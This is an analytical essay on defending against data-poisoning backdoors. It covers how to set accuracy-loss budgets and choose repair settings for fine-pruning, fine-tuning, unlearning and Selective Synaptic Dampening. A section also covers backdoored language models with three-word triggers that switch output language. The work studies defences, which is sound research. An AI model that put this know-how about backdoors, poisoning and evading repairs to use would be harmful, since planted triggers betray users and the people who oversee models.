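How much accuracy loss a defender allows can determine whether a defence has any chance of working. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* tests four repairs with a two-point limit on that loss, using settings that Lukas and Kerschbaum had tuned against BadNets. The inherited pruning rate reduces accuracy too much, so the paper lowers it to 0.1%, the highest rate that stays within the limit. The paper lists the inherited rate as 10%, which suggests a hundredfold cut. It prunes only the last convolutional layer, which has 512 filters (pattern detectors) in this network. If the rate is a share of filters, 0.1% is one filter at most.

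Fine-pruning at this rate reduced the attack success of the weakest backdoor from 80.1% to 73.5%. It lowered the success of the two stronger ones by at most 0.3 points, and none of the other three repairs lowered attack success by more than one point. These results show that the repairs fail within a two-point budget, but not how well fine-pruning would work if the defender accepted a larger loss.

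For fine-tuning, the paper does show what happens with larger losses. It describes a linear trade-off, in which each extra point of accuracy the defender allows the model to lose reduces attack success by roughly the same amount. The trade-off has no point beyond which more repair stops being worthwhile, so it gives no reason to prefer a loss of two points to one or five.

Neural Cleanse is an exception to this pattern. It hardly lowers clean accuracy, so raising the budget from two points to five makes no difference. A defender using such a method needs another stopping rule, such as a fixed number of training steps.

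A 2026 paper, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, applies its 5% limit to two kinds of repair besides pruning. The researchers add random noise to the weights only up to that limit. They also clip the largest weights at various thresholds and report the strongest clipping that keeps the accuracy loss within 5%, as the budget rule requires. They limit pruning because too much of it removes the backdoor but makes the model unusable. They instead limit fine-tuning to five passes through the data, because fine-tuning for long enough amounts to retraining the model and would always succeed.

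### Who should set the budget

Some limit is necessary because, as Lukas and Kerschbaum point out, resetting all the weights removes any backdoor but leaves a useless model. But this only rules out very large losses and gives no basis for choosing between a δ of one, two or five points.

The same loss of accuracy can also matter more for one model than for another. The CIFAR-10 models started at about 95% accuracy, so losing two points raises the number of mistakes from 5 to 7 in every 100 images, a 40% increase. The ImageNet models started at about 70%, so the same loss raises mistakes from 30 to 32, an increase of about 7%.

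The accuracy lost in removing a backdoor varies too, and the attacker can influence it. Lukas and Kerschbaum lost about one point of accuracy when they repaired a CIFAR-10 model trained on ten poisoned images, and nearly two when the model was trained on 2,000. For CLIP, removing many of the backdoors required a larger loss, up to eight points, when the defender had trusted data equal to 1% of the training set. Most of the CLIP backdoors therefore survived when the loss was limited to two points. A researcher who allowed eight points would have reported much better results for the same repair. Researchers therefore have a reason to set a low limit when they propose an attack and a high one when they propose a defence.

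In principle, the right budget depends on what mistakes and attacks cost. Let *q* be the expected share of inputs that carry a trigger, allowing for the chance that the model has no backdoor. Let *k* be the harm from a successful attack, compared with an ordinary mistake. If *q* is small, a stronger repair that lowers clean accuracy by ΔA and attack success by ΔS is worthwhile when

*q* × *k* × ΔS > ΔA

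For the Blended model, raising the fine-tuning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers accuracy by 1.24 points and attack success by 12.58 points. The higher rate is worthwhile if *q* × *k* is greater than about 0.1. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, a successful attack has to be about 1,000 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. That might be true of a system that controls entry to a building, but probably not of one that sorts holiday photographs. The operator can estimate *k* better than the researcher who designed the repair, but both can only guess *q* and ΔS.

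Researchers sometimes avoid choosing a budget by combining the two measures into one score. Lin and colleagues use a rating that equals

(ΔS − ΔA + 1) / 2

where a negative ΔS or ΔA counts as zero. This gives a point of clean accuracy the same weight as a point of attack success, as if *q* × *k* were 1. In their Tiny-ImageNet tests, one pruning method removed a BadNets backdoor completely but reduced clean accuracy from 56.2% to 21.9%. It still scored 0.83 out of 1, even though the researchers themselves call that method's accuracy losses on this dataset unacceptable.

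Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that the right balance between keeping clean accuracy and removing the backdoor depends on how people will use the model, so researchers should publish the whole trade-off curve and let users choose from it. They measured clean accuracy and attack success every 50 training steps on CIFAR-10 and every 200 on ImageNet. Readers can then see what the repair achieves for the loss of clean accuracy they can accept, whether that is one point or five. Lukas and Kerschbaum still used a two-point limit for their comparisons, arguing that a stated limit makes results easier to reproduce. That is a good reason to set a limit in a benchmark, but a particular user may need a different one.

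Publishing the curve solves the problem for readers of an experiment, but a defender with a suspect model can measure only accuracy, not attack success. Lukas and Kerschbaum offer a partial solution. The defender uses some of the trusted data to plant a BadNets backdoor in the defender's own model. Because the defender knows this trigger, they can measure both quantities and find the settings with the lowest attack success within the budget. Lukas and Kerschbaum repeated this search for each dataset, network and amount of trusted data, then used the chosen settings against every attack. The defender doesn't need to know the real attacker's trigger, so this is not oracle tuning.

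The method works only if the unknown backdoor responds to repair in much the same way as the planted one. The settings that did so little against the backdoors in *Universal Backdoor Attacks* came from a search of this kind. Retuning the settings for fine-tuning and fine-pruning on the new attack brought no significant improvement, so the choice of planted trigger was probably not what limited those two repairs. But a defender who had seen them work on a planted BadNets trigger could easily have believed that the real backdoor was gone too.

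## Whether it matters that the true clean accuracy is unknown

A defender who sets an accuracy budget measures losses from the suspect model's starting accuracy. A common objection is that the defender doesn't know the true clean accuracy. People who say this may mean that the defender has only a sample of images, so every accuracy figure is an estimate, or that the defender doesn't know the reference accuracy, which the model would have reached without poisoning. They may also mean that the defender has no clean labels and can't measure accuracy at all. A lack of labels prevents tuning by accuracy, while the other two problems mostly limit what the defender can conclude about the repaired model.

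### Estimates from a sample

Sampling error affects anyone who tests a classifier on a few hundred images, whether or not the model has a backdoor. The defender can allow for it by accepting a repair only if the estimated loss plus the margin of error is within the budget. Suppose the estimated loss is one point and the budget is two. In the earlier example with 500 shared images, the margin was 1.5 points, so the true loss could be as high as 2.5 and the defender would reject the repair. With 2,500 images, the margin was 0.7 points, and the defender would accept the same repair.

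Because of this caution, a defender with few images will often choose a weaker repair than the budget really allows, which may leave more of the backdoor in place. That is a good reason to collect more images, but it doesn't make tuning on the few they have illegitimate.

### Relative budgets and absolute floors

Let *R* stand for the reference accuracy, which the defender can't find by collecting more images. A repair with setting *h* leaves the model *R* − A(*h*) short of the reference. To compare two settings, the defender subtracts one shortfall from the other:

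[*R* − A(*h*₁)] − [*R* − A(*h*₂)] = A(*h*₂) − A(*h*₁)

*R* cancels out. The setting with the higher clean accuracy is closer to the reference, whatever the reference is. An accuracy budget doesn't involve *R* either, because it limits the loss relative to the starting accuracy, A(0). An absolute floor is different. It requires the repaired model to come within δ points of the reference:

A(*h*) ≥ *R* − δ

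Let *g* = *R* − A(0) be the accuracy that the model lost through poisoning. The floor then amounts to

A(0) − A(*h*) ≤ δ − *g*

This is a relative budget minus the damage from poisoning. A defender who doesn't know *g* can't apply it. If *g* is larger than δ, a model passes only if the repair makes it more accurate than it was before.

Suppose a suspect model has a starting accuracy of 91% and a reference accuracy of 94%, and the defender allows a loss of two percentage points. The minimum acceptable accuracy is then 89% under the relative rule and 92% under the absolute rule.

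| Model (invented figures) | Clean accuracy | Relative rule | Absolute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 91% | Accept | Reject |
| Mild repair | 90% | Accept | Reject |
| Strong repair | 89% | Accept | Reject |
| Very strong repair | 88% | Reject | Reject |

The absolute rule rejects even the untouched model, so it doesn't help the defender choose between these repairs.

Real models can behave similarly. In the BadNets experiment of Xu and colleagues, the poisoned models averaged 91.64% clean accuracy, and matching models that were never poisoned averaged 93.71%. A floor two points below the unpoisoned average would be 91.71%, so the average poisoned model would fall below it before any repair. Fine-tuning lowered the poisoned models' average by about one point, to 90.6%, which is well within a limit of two points below their own starting accuracy. The same fine-tuning left the unpoisoned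 models at about 93.6%.

The relative rule therefore accepts a model about three points worse than clean training would have produced. This matters if the defender is deciding whether to repair or replace the model, but they can base that decision on what the task requires. If a sorting system is worth running only above 88% accuracy, the defender can test whether the model exceeds that threshold on clean images without knowing *R*.

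Xu and colleagues nearly state the objection about the reference accuracy, though they are criticising how people read benchmark results. They complain that a defence's published loss of accuracy "inherits where the victim (the poisoned model) started". They also point out that the starting accuracy cancels out when researchers rank defences against the same attack, for the same reason that *R* cancels out above.

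A low starting accuracy can still mislead a defender if ordinary training would raise it. BackdoorBench trains its models for WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, for 100 passes through the data. Its schedule doesn't lower the learning rate until pass 100, when training ends, so the reduction never takes effect. Xu and colleagues found that models trained this way on clean data reached 91.5%, compared with 94.2% under a schedule that lowers the rate gradually. The poisoned WaNet models started at about 90%, and fine-tuning raised them to about 93%. A defender who allowed a two-point loss from the starting accuracy would accept about 88%, five points below what fine-tuning alone can reach. Measuring the loss from the highest accuracy seen so far avoids this.

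BackdoorBench also trains the Input-aware attack on this schedule. That probably explains why moderate fine-tuning made Lin and colleagues' Input-aware model more accurate than it was before repair.

### Evidence that backdoors leave accuracy intact

A common reply to the objection is that a stealthy backdoor barely changes clean accuracy, so the defender can use the starting accuracy as the reference. The ImageNet results in *Universal Backdoor Attacks* support this. A clean model reached 68.49% accuracy, and twelve models trained with at most 0.62% of the images poisoned reached between 68.51% and 69.78%. Only six learned a backdoor that worked reliably, with attack success of about 75% or more, and those six scored between 68.77% and 69.78%. Since there is only one clean model to compare against, the poisoned models' small advantage may well be chance, but the figures show no sign that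 the backdoors reduced accuracy.

Attackers have a reason to keep accuracy up because, the paper argues, a drop on a validation set would be enough to reveal the backdoor. But a validation set gives the victim only a measured accuracy, such as 68.9%. To recognise a drop, the victim must also know what accuracy to expect, which is the reference accuracy. Using the argument to show that the reference doesn't matter is therefore circular. It assumes that the gap is small because victims would notice a large one, and that they would notice because they already know roughly what the reference is. On ImageNet they do know, since public models of the same design have published scores, and the models in *Universal Backdoor Attacks* match those scores. Someone training on a new dataset has no such figure.

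Even a defender who notices a shortfall can't be sure that poisoning caused it. In Xu and colleagues' tests, changing only the learning-rate schedule moved the accuracy of the never-poisoned models by 2.6 to 2.7 points. Poisoning with BadNets lowered accuracy by about 2.1 points. A defender whose model fell two points short of a published score might reasonably blame the training settings.

The gap is also larger in some experiments than in the ImageNet ones. In *Trap and Replace*, normal training on clean CIFAR-10 data gave 89.81% accuracy. Poisoning 10% of the images lowered accuracy for all ten attacks, by less than one percentage point for eight of them, 1.5 points for a version of BadNets and 3.5 points for a clean-label attack. The clean-label attack may have done the most damage because it adds noise to correctly labelled pictures to make their real features hard to learn.

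The difference is probably due partly to the amount of poison. The CIFAR-10 attackers altered at least 16 times as large a share of the data as the ImageNet attackers did, although the datasets and networks also differ. Xu and colleagues found that raising the BadNets poisoning rate from 5% to 20% lowered the starting accuracy, but extra poison didn't lower it with two other attacks. Attackers also have a reason to add more poison. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that it makes a backdoor harder to remove, though also easier to detect.

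A defender who keeps to a relative budget of δ ends up at most δ + *g* below the reference, but knows only δ and can only guess *g*. For the ten CIFAR-10 attacks and a two-point budget, the maximum shortfall ranges from 2.2 to 5.5 points.

### When the starting accuracy is a poor guide

Some attackers poison data to make the model less accurate, without planting a backdoor. The starting accuracy is then already reduced, and the defender wants to restore it, so a budget that allows a further loss makes little sense. But a defender with clean labels is better placed here than against a backdoor, because clean accuracy directly measures whether the defence has worked. Choosing the setting with the highest clean accuracy is therefore the right rule for this kind of poisoning, although it is a poor one for removing backdoors.

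A defender without clean labels loses that advantage. In *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* (2021), the defender has only the suspect training set, with no samples known to be clean. One of the defender's aims is to stay as close as possible to the accuracy of a classifier trained on unpoisoned data, but the defender doesn't know this reference accuracy and so cannot check how close the result is.

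*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) describes attacks on models that predict a number instead of a class. In some cases, the defended model performed worse than an unprotected one. A defender with clean data could discover this by testing both models, without knowing the true clean accuracy. Some of these defences already require a clean validation set. With the others, a defender who has no such set could make the model worse without realising it.

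Defences that work during training raise another problem, because the defender has no finished model against which to measure a loss of accuracy. *Trap and Replace* reports that Anti-Backdoor Learning produced a model with 72.7% accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, compared with 89.8% for normal training. The examples the defence isolated for unlearning were all clean, so the model lost useful information. On the ten poisoned versions of the dataset, accuracy with the same defence ranged from 60.1% to 86.4%. A defender who saw 72.7% would therefore have no reason to think the data was clean.

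The paper used the default settings for poisoned data on both clean and poisoned data, because a defender doesn't know which they have. It suggests that the developers of Anti-Backdoor Learning found no significant loss on clean data because they had used different settings for it. Choosing settings that way requires knowing whether the data is poisoned.

Xu and colleagues give a formula for what such a defence costs on average. If the chance of a backdoor is *p*, the expected loss of accuracy is

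(1 − *p*) × (loss on a clean model) + *p* × (loss on a backdoored model)

In *Trap and Replace*, Anti-Backdoor Learning lowered accuracy by 17.1 points when the training data was clean and by 2.0 points when it was poisoned with one version of BadNets. If one dataset in ten were poisoned with that attack, the expected loss would be 15.6 points, but a researcher who tested only on poisoned datasets would report a loss of 2.0 points. Repairs made after training often do less harm. Lin and colleagues ran several on clean models and found that most did little damage, although one damaged a Tiny-ImageNet model.

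The defender can get a starting accuracy by also training a model on the same data without any defence. The defender doesn't have to deploy this model, only measure its clean accuracy and apply a relative budget as usual. In the clean-data experiment, comparing the two models would have revealed the 17-point loss. The drawback is a second training run, which takes little compute for CIFAR-10 but may take too much for a very large model.

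Clean accuracy is harder to estimate for a private task, because a company that trains a classifier on its own customer records can't look up what similar models score. An older model may give a rough idea, but the company has probably changed the data or the network since then. Training on the trusted examples alone usually gives an estimate that is too low, because the model has much less data to learn from. The company can still compare repairs and enforce a relative budget. But if the starting accuracy is 91%, it can't tell whether the task is hard or the poisoning lowered it by three points.

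### Language models

A language model that only sorts film reviews into positive and negative has a single accuracy, but one that writes text doesn't, because most requests have many acceptable answers. Researchers therefore use a set of benchmarks to check whether a repair has damaged a text-writing model.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in six language models of roughly one to eight billion parameters. Each backdoor responded to a sequence of three unusual words, for example by switching the output to French or making the model write in capitals. They then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on text in which that backdoor's trigger had no special effect. They checked for damage with benchmarks including HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a passage), ARC-Easy (school science questions) and MMLU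 (exam questions on many subjects). They report that removing one backdoor could also suppress others without harming the model's performance.

A defender can give each benchmark its own budget, relative to the suspect model's score. This still doesn't require the reference, but the defender has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose a repair lowers the MMLU score by six points and leaves the other two scores unchanged. The average loss is two points, so the repair passes a two-point budget for the average even though it has done real damage. Requiring every benchmark to stay within its own budget prevents this but increases false alarms. If a harmless repair has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent benchmarks through sampling error alone, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one.

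Benchmarks also miss abilities that nobody thought to test. Bouger and colleagues cite evidence that a backdoor that switches the model's output language mostly uses the same parts of the model that normally control that language. Removing it could make the model worse at writing French, and English tests such as HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and MMLU might not show this. A defender should add tests for the abilities the repair is most likely to affect, but those abilities are difficult to identify without knowing what the backdoor does.

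Published scores don't provide the missing reference either. If an attacker poisoned the data before the developer trained and released the model, the published scores are those of the poisoned model. For example, the developers of Gaperon, one of the model families that Bouger and colleagues studied, deliberately included language-switching backdoors in the original training. Scores for the released models therefore can't show how well the same models would have done without the backdoors. Finding out would mean repeating the original training without the poisoned text.

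A control can at least show how much damage comes from further training in general. Bouger and colleagues trained one version of each model on the same kind of text without triggers, and the backdoors kept working. Comparing this control's benchmark scores with a repaired model's separates the effect of removing a backdoor from the effect of extra training. In an exploratory test, Xu and colleagues applied two repairs to backdoored versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, and MMLU accuracy fell by about 11.5 points on average. Never-poisoned versions lost about ten points from the same repairs. Xu and colleagues describe these repair settings as unsuitable for real use, so the size of the loss isn't typical. But the comparison suggests that the repairs would have done most of the damage even without a backdoor.

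### No clean labels

A defender without clean labels has no accuracy figure to compare or limit. The defender can still use unlabelled images to put an upper limit on the loss of accuracy, but not to tell which of two repairs is more accurate.

Several researchers regard this situation as normal. Shen, Tan and colleagues, in *Bi-perspective Splitting Defense*, call reliance on extra clean data "untenable due to increasing privacy concerns and data scarcity". Their objection is to defences that need clean examples to run, but it also applies to tuning, since a defender who can't get clean examples to run a defence can't get them to tune one either.

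*Trap and Replace* argues that a defender usually needs some clean samples anyway, to check that a model performs well before deploying it, and can set aside a few of them for the defence. This is persuasive for most companies, since an organisation with no trustworthy labelled examples couldn't tell whether its model worked, even if nobody had attacked it. The argument is weaker for a defender who relies on another developer's test results, or whose only labelled data comes from the same untrusted source as the training set.

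In that last case the defender has an accuracy figure, but it is misleading. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, consider a defender who has found only some of the poisoned examples, so the data used to check for damage still contains others. Removing the backdoor can then lower the measured accuracy even if the model classifies ordinary images as well as before. They conclude that a conventional search for settings finds only an optimum "for an ill-defined target".

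Simple arithmetic shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a share ε of the checking data carries the trigger and the attacker's false label. The measured accuracy is then

(1 − ε) × A(*h*) + ε × S(*h*)

because the backdoored model "correctly" predicts the false labels. Take a model with 93% clean accuracy, an attack success rate of 99% and 2% poison in the checking data, the highest rate in Schoepf and colleagues' main tests. Its measured accuracy is 93.1%. If a perfectly harmless repair reduces attack success to 1%, measured accuracy falls to 91.2%. The defender sees a loss of nearly two points, although clean accuracy hasn't changed. A two-point budget would leave almost no room for real damage, and a defender who simply chose the highest score would prefer a repair that kept the backdoor.

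How much the remaining poisoned images distort the measured accuracy depends on their labels. In the inspection experiment described earlier, about 1.3% of the images that passed were poisoned when the attacker had also changed the labels. On such a set, a successful repair would appear to lower accuracy by up to 1.3 percentage points. When the attacker had left the labels correct, about 9.5% of the images that passed were poisoned, but these would have little effect on the measured accuracy because a repaired model that recognises what they show still gets them right. They could still do harm if the defender used them to train the repair.

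## Choosing unlearning settings when only some of the poison is known

A defender who has found some of the poisoned examples can run them through a repaired model and see whether it still gives the attacker's label, since those examples contain the trigger. Clean data doesn't allow this test, which partly makes up for not knowing the attack success rate. But the rest of the poison is still in the training data, and the defender doesn't know how much is left.

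Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, named this problem and built a benchmark for it. They assume that a developer trains a model, then carefully checks a random sample of the training data and finds a random share of the poison. In their main CIFAR-10 test, they added a small white patch to 500 of the 50,000 training images and relabelled them as class zero, "airplane". They varied how much of this poison the defender had found, from 10% to 100%. To judge a repair, they measured how often the model gave the true class for new images with the patch. This is stricter than the attack success rate, because a patched truck that the model now calls a frog still counts as a failure.

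Deleting the identified images and retraining didn't help when the defender had found less than 80% of the poison. At 80%, the 100 poisoned images that remain are only 0.2% of the training data, but they are enough to plant the backdoor again. Most of the unlearning methods tested also failed because they keep training on the remaining data, which still includes the missed poison.

### Selective Synaptic Dampening

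The exception was Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which edits the model's weights directly and involves no further training. The defender estimates how important each weight is to a set of examples, meaning how sensitive the model's loss on them is to that weight. Let *P*ᵢ be the importance of weight *i* to the identified poison and *T*ᵢ its importance to the training data as a whole. The defender changes the weight only if

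*P*ᵢ > α × *T*ᵢ

and then multiplies it by λ*T*ᵢ / *P*ᵢ, or leaves it alone if that number is above 1. The threshold α determines which weights change, and λ determines by how much.

Suppose α is 10 and λ is 1. If a weight is 40 times as important to the identified poison as to the training data, it exceeds the threshold and the defender divides it by 40. A weight with a ratio of 3 stays the same. A lower α makes the repair stronger because more weights exceed the threshold. If α were 2, the defender would also divide the second weight by 3.

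The undiscovered poison does little harm here. If the defender has found 50 of the 500 poisoned images, the other 450 are 0.9% of the training data and barely affect the average importance of each weight. Using only the 50 images the defender had found, SSD restored the model's accuracy on triggered images in 1.8 minutes, compared with 50 minutes for retraining.

Goel and colleagues suggest that SSD works because a backdoor depends heavily on a few weights. In their backdoored model, some weights had importance ratios as high as about 800. They also tested a model trained with the labels swapped on half the cats and half the dogs. No weight in that model had a ratio above 200, and no setting of SSD made it better at telling cats from dogs.

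### Averaging accuracy and changed labels

Goel and colleagues call the choice of settings "surprisingly tricky". The setting with the best accuracy on a validation set may leave the backdoor in place, for the reasons given earlier. The defender may also not know the true labels of the identified poison, which are needed to check whether the repaired model classifies it correctly. In a test with half the poison identified, only a few of the SSD settings with the highest accuracy also removed the backdoor, so a defender looking only at accuracy would probably have missed them.

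Their solution is to give each setting *h* the score

½ V(*h*) + ½ C(*h*)

where V is accuracy on the validation set and C is the share of the identified poison for which the model's answer changes. The defender doesn't need true labels to calculate C, since any change counts. For SSD, they tried 50 combinations of α and λ in each test and kept the best.

Weighting the two measures equally makes changed labels count heavily in the score. Raising C from 90% to 100% adds five points to the score, enough to offset a ten-point loss of accuracy. Each extra changed label offsets a two-point loss of accuracy when the defender has found 50 poisoned images, and a ten-point loss when the defender has found only ten.

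Schoepf and colleagues point out that some of those labels shouldn't change. If the attacker picks images at random from ten classes, about a tenth of the poisoned images really are airplanes. A perfect repair wouldn't change their labels, so C should stop at about 90%. The defender can raise it further only by making the model misclassify real airplanes.

The table shows what this does to the score. It assumes a model with 90% accuracy in every class.

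| Model (invented figures) | Validation accuracy | Identified poison with a changed label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 90% | 0% | 45.0 |
| Backdoor removed, no damage | 90% | 90% | 90.0 |
| Backdoor removed, ten-point loss across all classes | 80% | 100% | 90.0 |
| Backdoor removed, but the model never answers "airplane" | 81% | 100% | 90.5 |

A model that never recognises an airplane scores higher than a perfectly repaired one whenever the repaired model's accuracy on airplanes is below 100%, because losing the class lowers overall accuracy by less than ten points and raises C by ten.

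The real results look similar. The CIFAR-10 model started at 90.52% accuracy, so losing one average class would lower accuracy by about 9.05 points. Goel and colleagues report that SSD lowered it by 8.94 points on average. The drop also stayed fairly steady as they varied the share of poison identified, with a standard deviation of 1.02 points. The match may be a coincidence, and the model's accuracy on each class would show whether it is.

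The explanation doesn't work as well for CIFAR-100. Only about 1% of its poisoned images are likely to belong to the target class already, so changing their labels can explain a loss of at most one point of accuracy, but SSD lost 3.25. Some of the loss must have another cause, such as errors in estimating which weights matter, which Schoepf and colleagues also blame.

### Contaminated checking data

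Schoepf and colleagues' other main criticism is of the accuracy half of the score. As explained earlier, undiscovered poison in the checking data can make a successful repair look harmful, and they argue that the defender then chooses a repair that is too weak.

Suppose 2% of the checking data is undiscovered poison, spread evenly over ten classes. A tenth of it really shows airplanes, so those answers still match the labels after a perfect repair. The other nine tenths now count as errors, and measured accuracy falls by

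2% × 0.9 = 1.8 points

This apparent loss hardly affects the equal average. The same repair changes the labels of 90% of the identified poison, so it loses 0.9 points of score for the apparent drop in accuracy and gains 45 for the changed labels. If a weaker repair removed only half the backdoor, both numbers would halve, so the gain would still be 50 times the loss. Contamination at this level can't by itself make the defender stop too early under this rule if the identified and undiscovered poison respond to the repair in the same way.

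It is also unclear whether the validation set was contaminated. Goel and colleagues report measuring accuracy on a validation set and treat the result as accuracy on inputs that the manipulation doesn't affect, which implies that the images had no triggers. Schoepf and colleagues also call it validation data when they summarise the rule and describe their experiments, but in their criticism they treat it as the remaining training data, which contains undiscovered poison. If the validation images were clean, the criticism doesn't apply to the published results, but it still applies to a defender who takes a validation set from the poisoned training data without checking it.

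### Searching with the identified poison alone

Schoepf and colleagues propose a search in which the defender gradually strengthens the repair and stops when the model no longer assigns the attacker's label to most of the identified poison. The search doesn't measure clean accuracy. With SSD, it works as follows.

1. The defender calculates the importance of every weight to the training data and to the identified poison. This happens only once.
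2. The defender sets a starting strength, *s*, equal to the identified poison's share of the training data multiplied by a start factor of 25. For 50 images out of 50,000, *s* is 0.001 × 25 = 0.025.
3. The defender sets α so that log(1 + 100*s*) per cent of the weights exceed it. With a natural logarithm, this is 1.25% of the weights for *s* = 0.025.
4. The defender applies SSD to the original model with this α, keeping λ at 1.
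5. The defender measures how often the repaired model still gives the attacker's label for the identified poison. If the figure is above a stopping level ρ, set at 20% of its original value, the defender multiplies *s* by 1.1 and returns to step 3.
6. The defender keeps the first model that falls below the stopping level.

The stopping level ρ is set to 20%, based on the number of classes. With ten classes, about 10% of the identified poison should keep its label after a perfect repair, and the other ten percentage points are a safety margin. A defender can work this out without seeing the attack success rate. Tests of other values showed that 20% wasn't the best choice for CIFAR-10, but the main results still use it. Values below about 10% damaged the model, and values of 50% or more ended the repair before the backdoor was gone.

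The start factor is harder to interpret. It is meant to make the first repair mild, and Schoepf and colleagues say that a smaller factor would save time. But in the formula as printed, a smaller factor makes the first repair weaker and adds steps. Their explanation would fit if the defender divided by 25. Anyone using the method should check that the first repair leaves nearly all the identified poison with the attacker's label, because otherwise the search may start with a repair that is already too strong.

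The search is fast because the defender calculates the importances only once. On CIFAR-10, that calculation took just over four seconds, and each extra step took about 0.2 seconds.

### The same method under two selection rules

Schoepf and colleagues tested the search on the benchmark's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, with 0.2%, 1% or 2% of the training data poisoned. The table gives averages over all tests in which the defender had found between 10% and 100% of the poison. "Poison healed" is the accuracy on triggered test images, as a percentage of the accuracy that retraining without any poisoned examples would achieve. Even an unrepaired model scores above zero, partly because some triggered images really belong to the target class.

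| Repair | How the defender chose the settings | Poison healed | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.24% | 0 |
| Retraining without the identified poison | Same as original training | 40.68% | +0.04 points |
| SSD | Equal average | 83.41% | −5.68 points |
| SSD | New search | 87.52% | −3.76 points |
| XLF | New search | 93.72% | −1.41 points |

XLF is a version of SSD that estimates importance differently, so that errors are less likely to push a harmless weight over the threshold. It has the best results in the table, but it differs from the original SSD experiment in both the repair and the selection rule. The two SSD rows are better evidence about tuning because both use the same repair. Changing how the defender chose the settings healed 4.11 points more of the poison and preserved 1.92 points more accuracy. Since both measures improved, the new search can't just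 have picked a stronger or weaker repair along the same trade-off.

The paper's text overstates the accuracy gain. It says the new search caused only 46.13% of the damage that the earlier search did, but the figures in the table give 66%. The 46.13% matches the 2.62-point loss of LF, another variant of SSD, divided by SSD's original loss of 5.68 points.

The two searches differ in step size as well as in selection rule. The defender using the equal average chose from a coarse grid, in which α often jumped tenfold between values. The new search moves in small steps, so it could have done better just by trying more values. However, when Schoepf and colleagues doubled *s* at each step, SSD healed 90.04% of the poison and lost 4.17 points of accuracy, still better than the equal average on both measures. Step size is therefore probably not the main reason for the improvement.

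In the tests where the defender had found all the poison, contamination couldn't have affected the choice of settings. The new search still did better, healing 91.95% and losing 2.32 points, compared with 85.89% and 4.07 points for the equal average. This suggests that rewarding changes to correct labels did more harm than contaminated checking data.

The accuracy loss for SSD varied widely around the average. Its standard deviation was 4.42 points with the equal average and 5.98 with the new search, so some of the repaired models were still badly damaged.

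### What the new search assumes

The search depends on the identified poison being typical of the rest. Goel and colleagues make the same assumption, which is reasonable if the defender inspects a random sample. But an automatic detector may find only the most obvious examples. If an attacker used two triggers and the detector found images with only one of them, the search would stop when that trigger no longer worked, even though the other could still work.

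Random inspection fits the assumption better, but it is slow. To find about 50 of 500 poisoned images, the defender has to inspect a tenth of the training data (5,000 images), which takes about 14 hours at ten seconds each.

The inspectors in the labelling experiment described earlier also made mistakes. They missed about 11% of poisoned images with altered pictures and labels, and rejected about 9% of clean ones. At those rates, inspecting 4,950 clean and 50 poisoned images would flag about 445 clean images as poison and only 44 or 45 poisoned ones. The model should keep giving the clean images their current labels, so if they make up more than about 11% of the flagged images, even a perfect repair leaves over 20% of the labels unchanged, and the search continues until it damages the model. The defender therefore needs to check the flagged images again before using them.

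But the same inspection would also leave about 4,500 accepted images, only five or six of them poisoned, which is enough to measure clean accuracy fairly precisely. A defender who finds poison by inspecting a random sample will therefore usually have a nearly clean set as well, and has little reason to tune without it. If the defender learns of the poison from a tip-off or an automatic detector, there may be no such set.

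The defender can also misjudge a repair when few poisoned images are known. In the benchmark's hardest standard case, the defender has found ten of the 100 poisoned images. On average, one of the ten already belongs to the target class, but there is about a 7% chance that three or more do. A perfect repair would then leave at least 30% of the labels unchanged, and the defender would keep strengthening the repair when they should stop.

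Schoepf and colleagues regard poisoned images that already have the right label as mainly a byproduct of the benchmark, because a real attacker would gain nothing from them. This overlooks clean-label attacks, where all the identified poison is correctly labelled and a perfect repair should change the model's predictions for almost none of it. Neither the new search nor the equal average suits these attacks, because the search would continue until the model misclassified about 80% of these images, and the average would also reward changing the model's predictions for them.

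The search also assumes that serious damage begins only after the backdoor is gone, which isn't always true. When it is, the defender can use the identified poison to judge both when the repair has worked and when to stop. But in another experiment, Schoepf and colleagues placed the trigger in a random corner of each poisoned image and trained a vision transformer, a different kind of image network, on ten classes from ImageNet. SSD with the new search lowered clean accuracy by 12.38 points on average. A defender with a few hundred clean images would have noticed this loss, but the search doesn't measure clean accuracy.

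XLF did better with the same search settings. On the same network, it healed 97.28% of an ordinary BadNets attack and lost 0.51 points of accuracy. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it healed 70.83% and lost 0.36 points. These results are good evidence that a defender can reuse the settings without retuning them for each network, but they don't guarantee that the backdoor will be removed.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

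Later researchers make very different assumptions about what the defender knows. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, assumes that model owners have already identified the poisoned data. Its results therefore can't show how well a method works when some of the poison has not been found.

Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, also assume that the defender knows every example to remove, though they study unlearning in general and not backdoors. When the aim is to remove the influence of bad examples, they choose the settings with the lowest value of

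λ × (increase in validation error) − (1 − λ) × (error on the examples to remove)

Here λ is the weight given to accuracy, not SSD's dampening constant. A repair that improves accuracy is scored as if accuracy had not changed. The validation images come from neither the training set nor the test set. With λ at 0.5, the score is close to the equal average, and ten more percentage points of changed labels can again offset a ten-point loss of accuracy. With λ at 0.9, they can offset a loss of only 1.1 points. A higher λ therefore limits the damage, but the score still rewards changing labels that were correct.

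Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) keep the assumption of partial knowledge in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*. They report high accuracy on the affected data when the defender has identified only ten of 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Their method takes one step of reverse training, resets a chosen share of the weights and then trains the model on the remaining data. The defender still has to choose the size of the reverse step and how many weights to reset.

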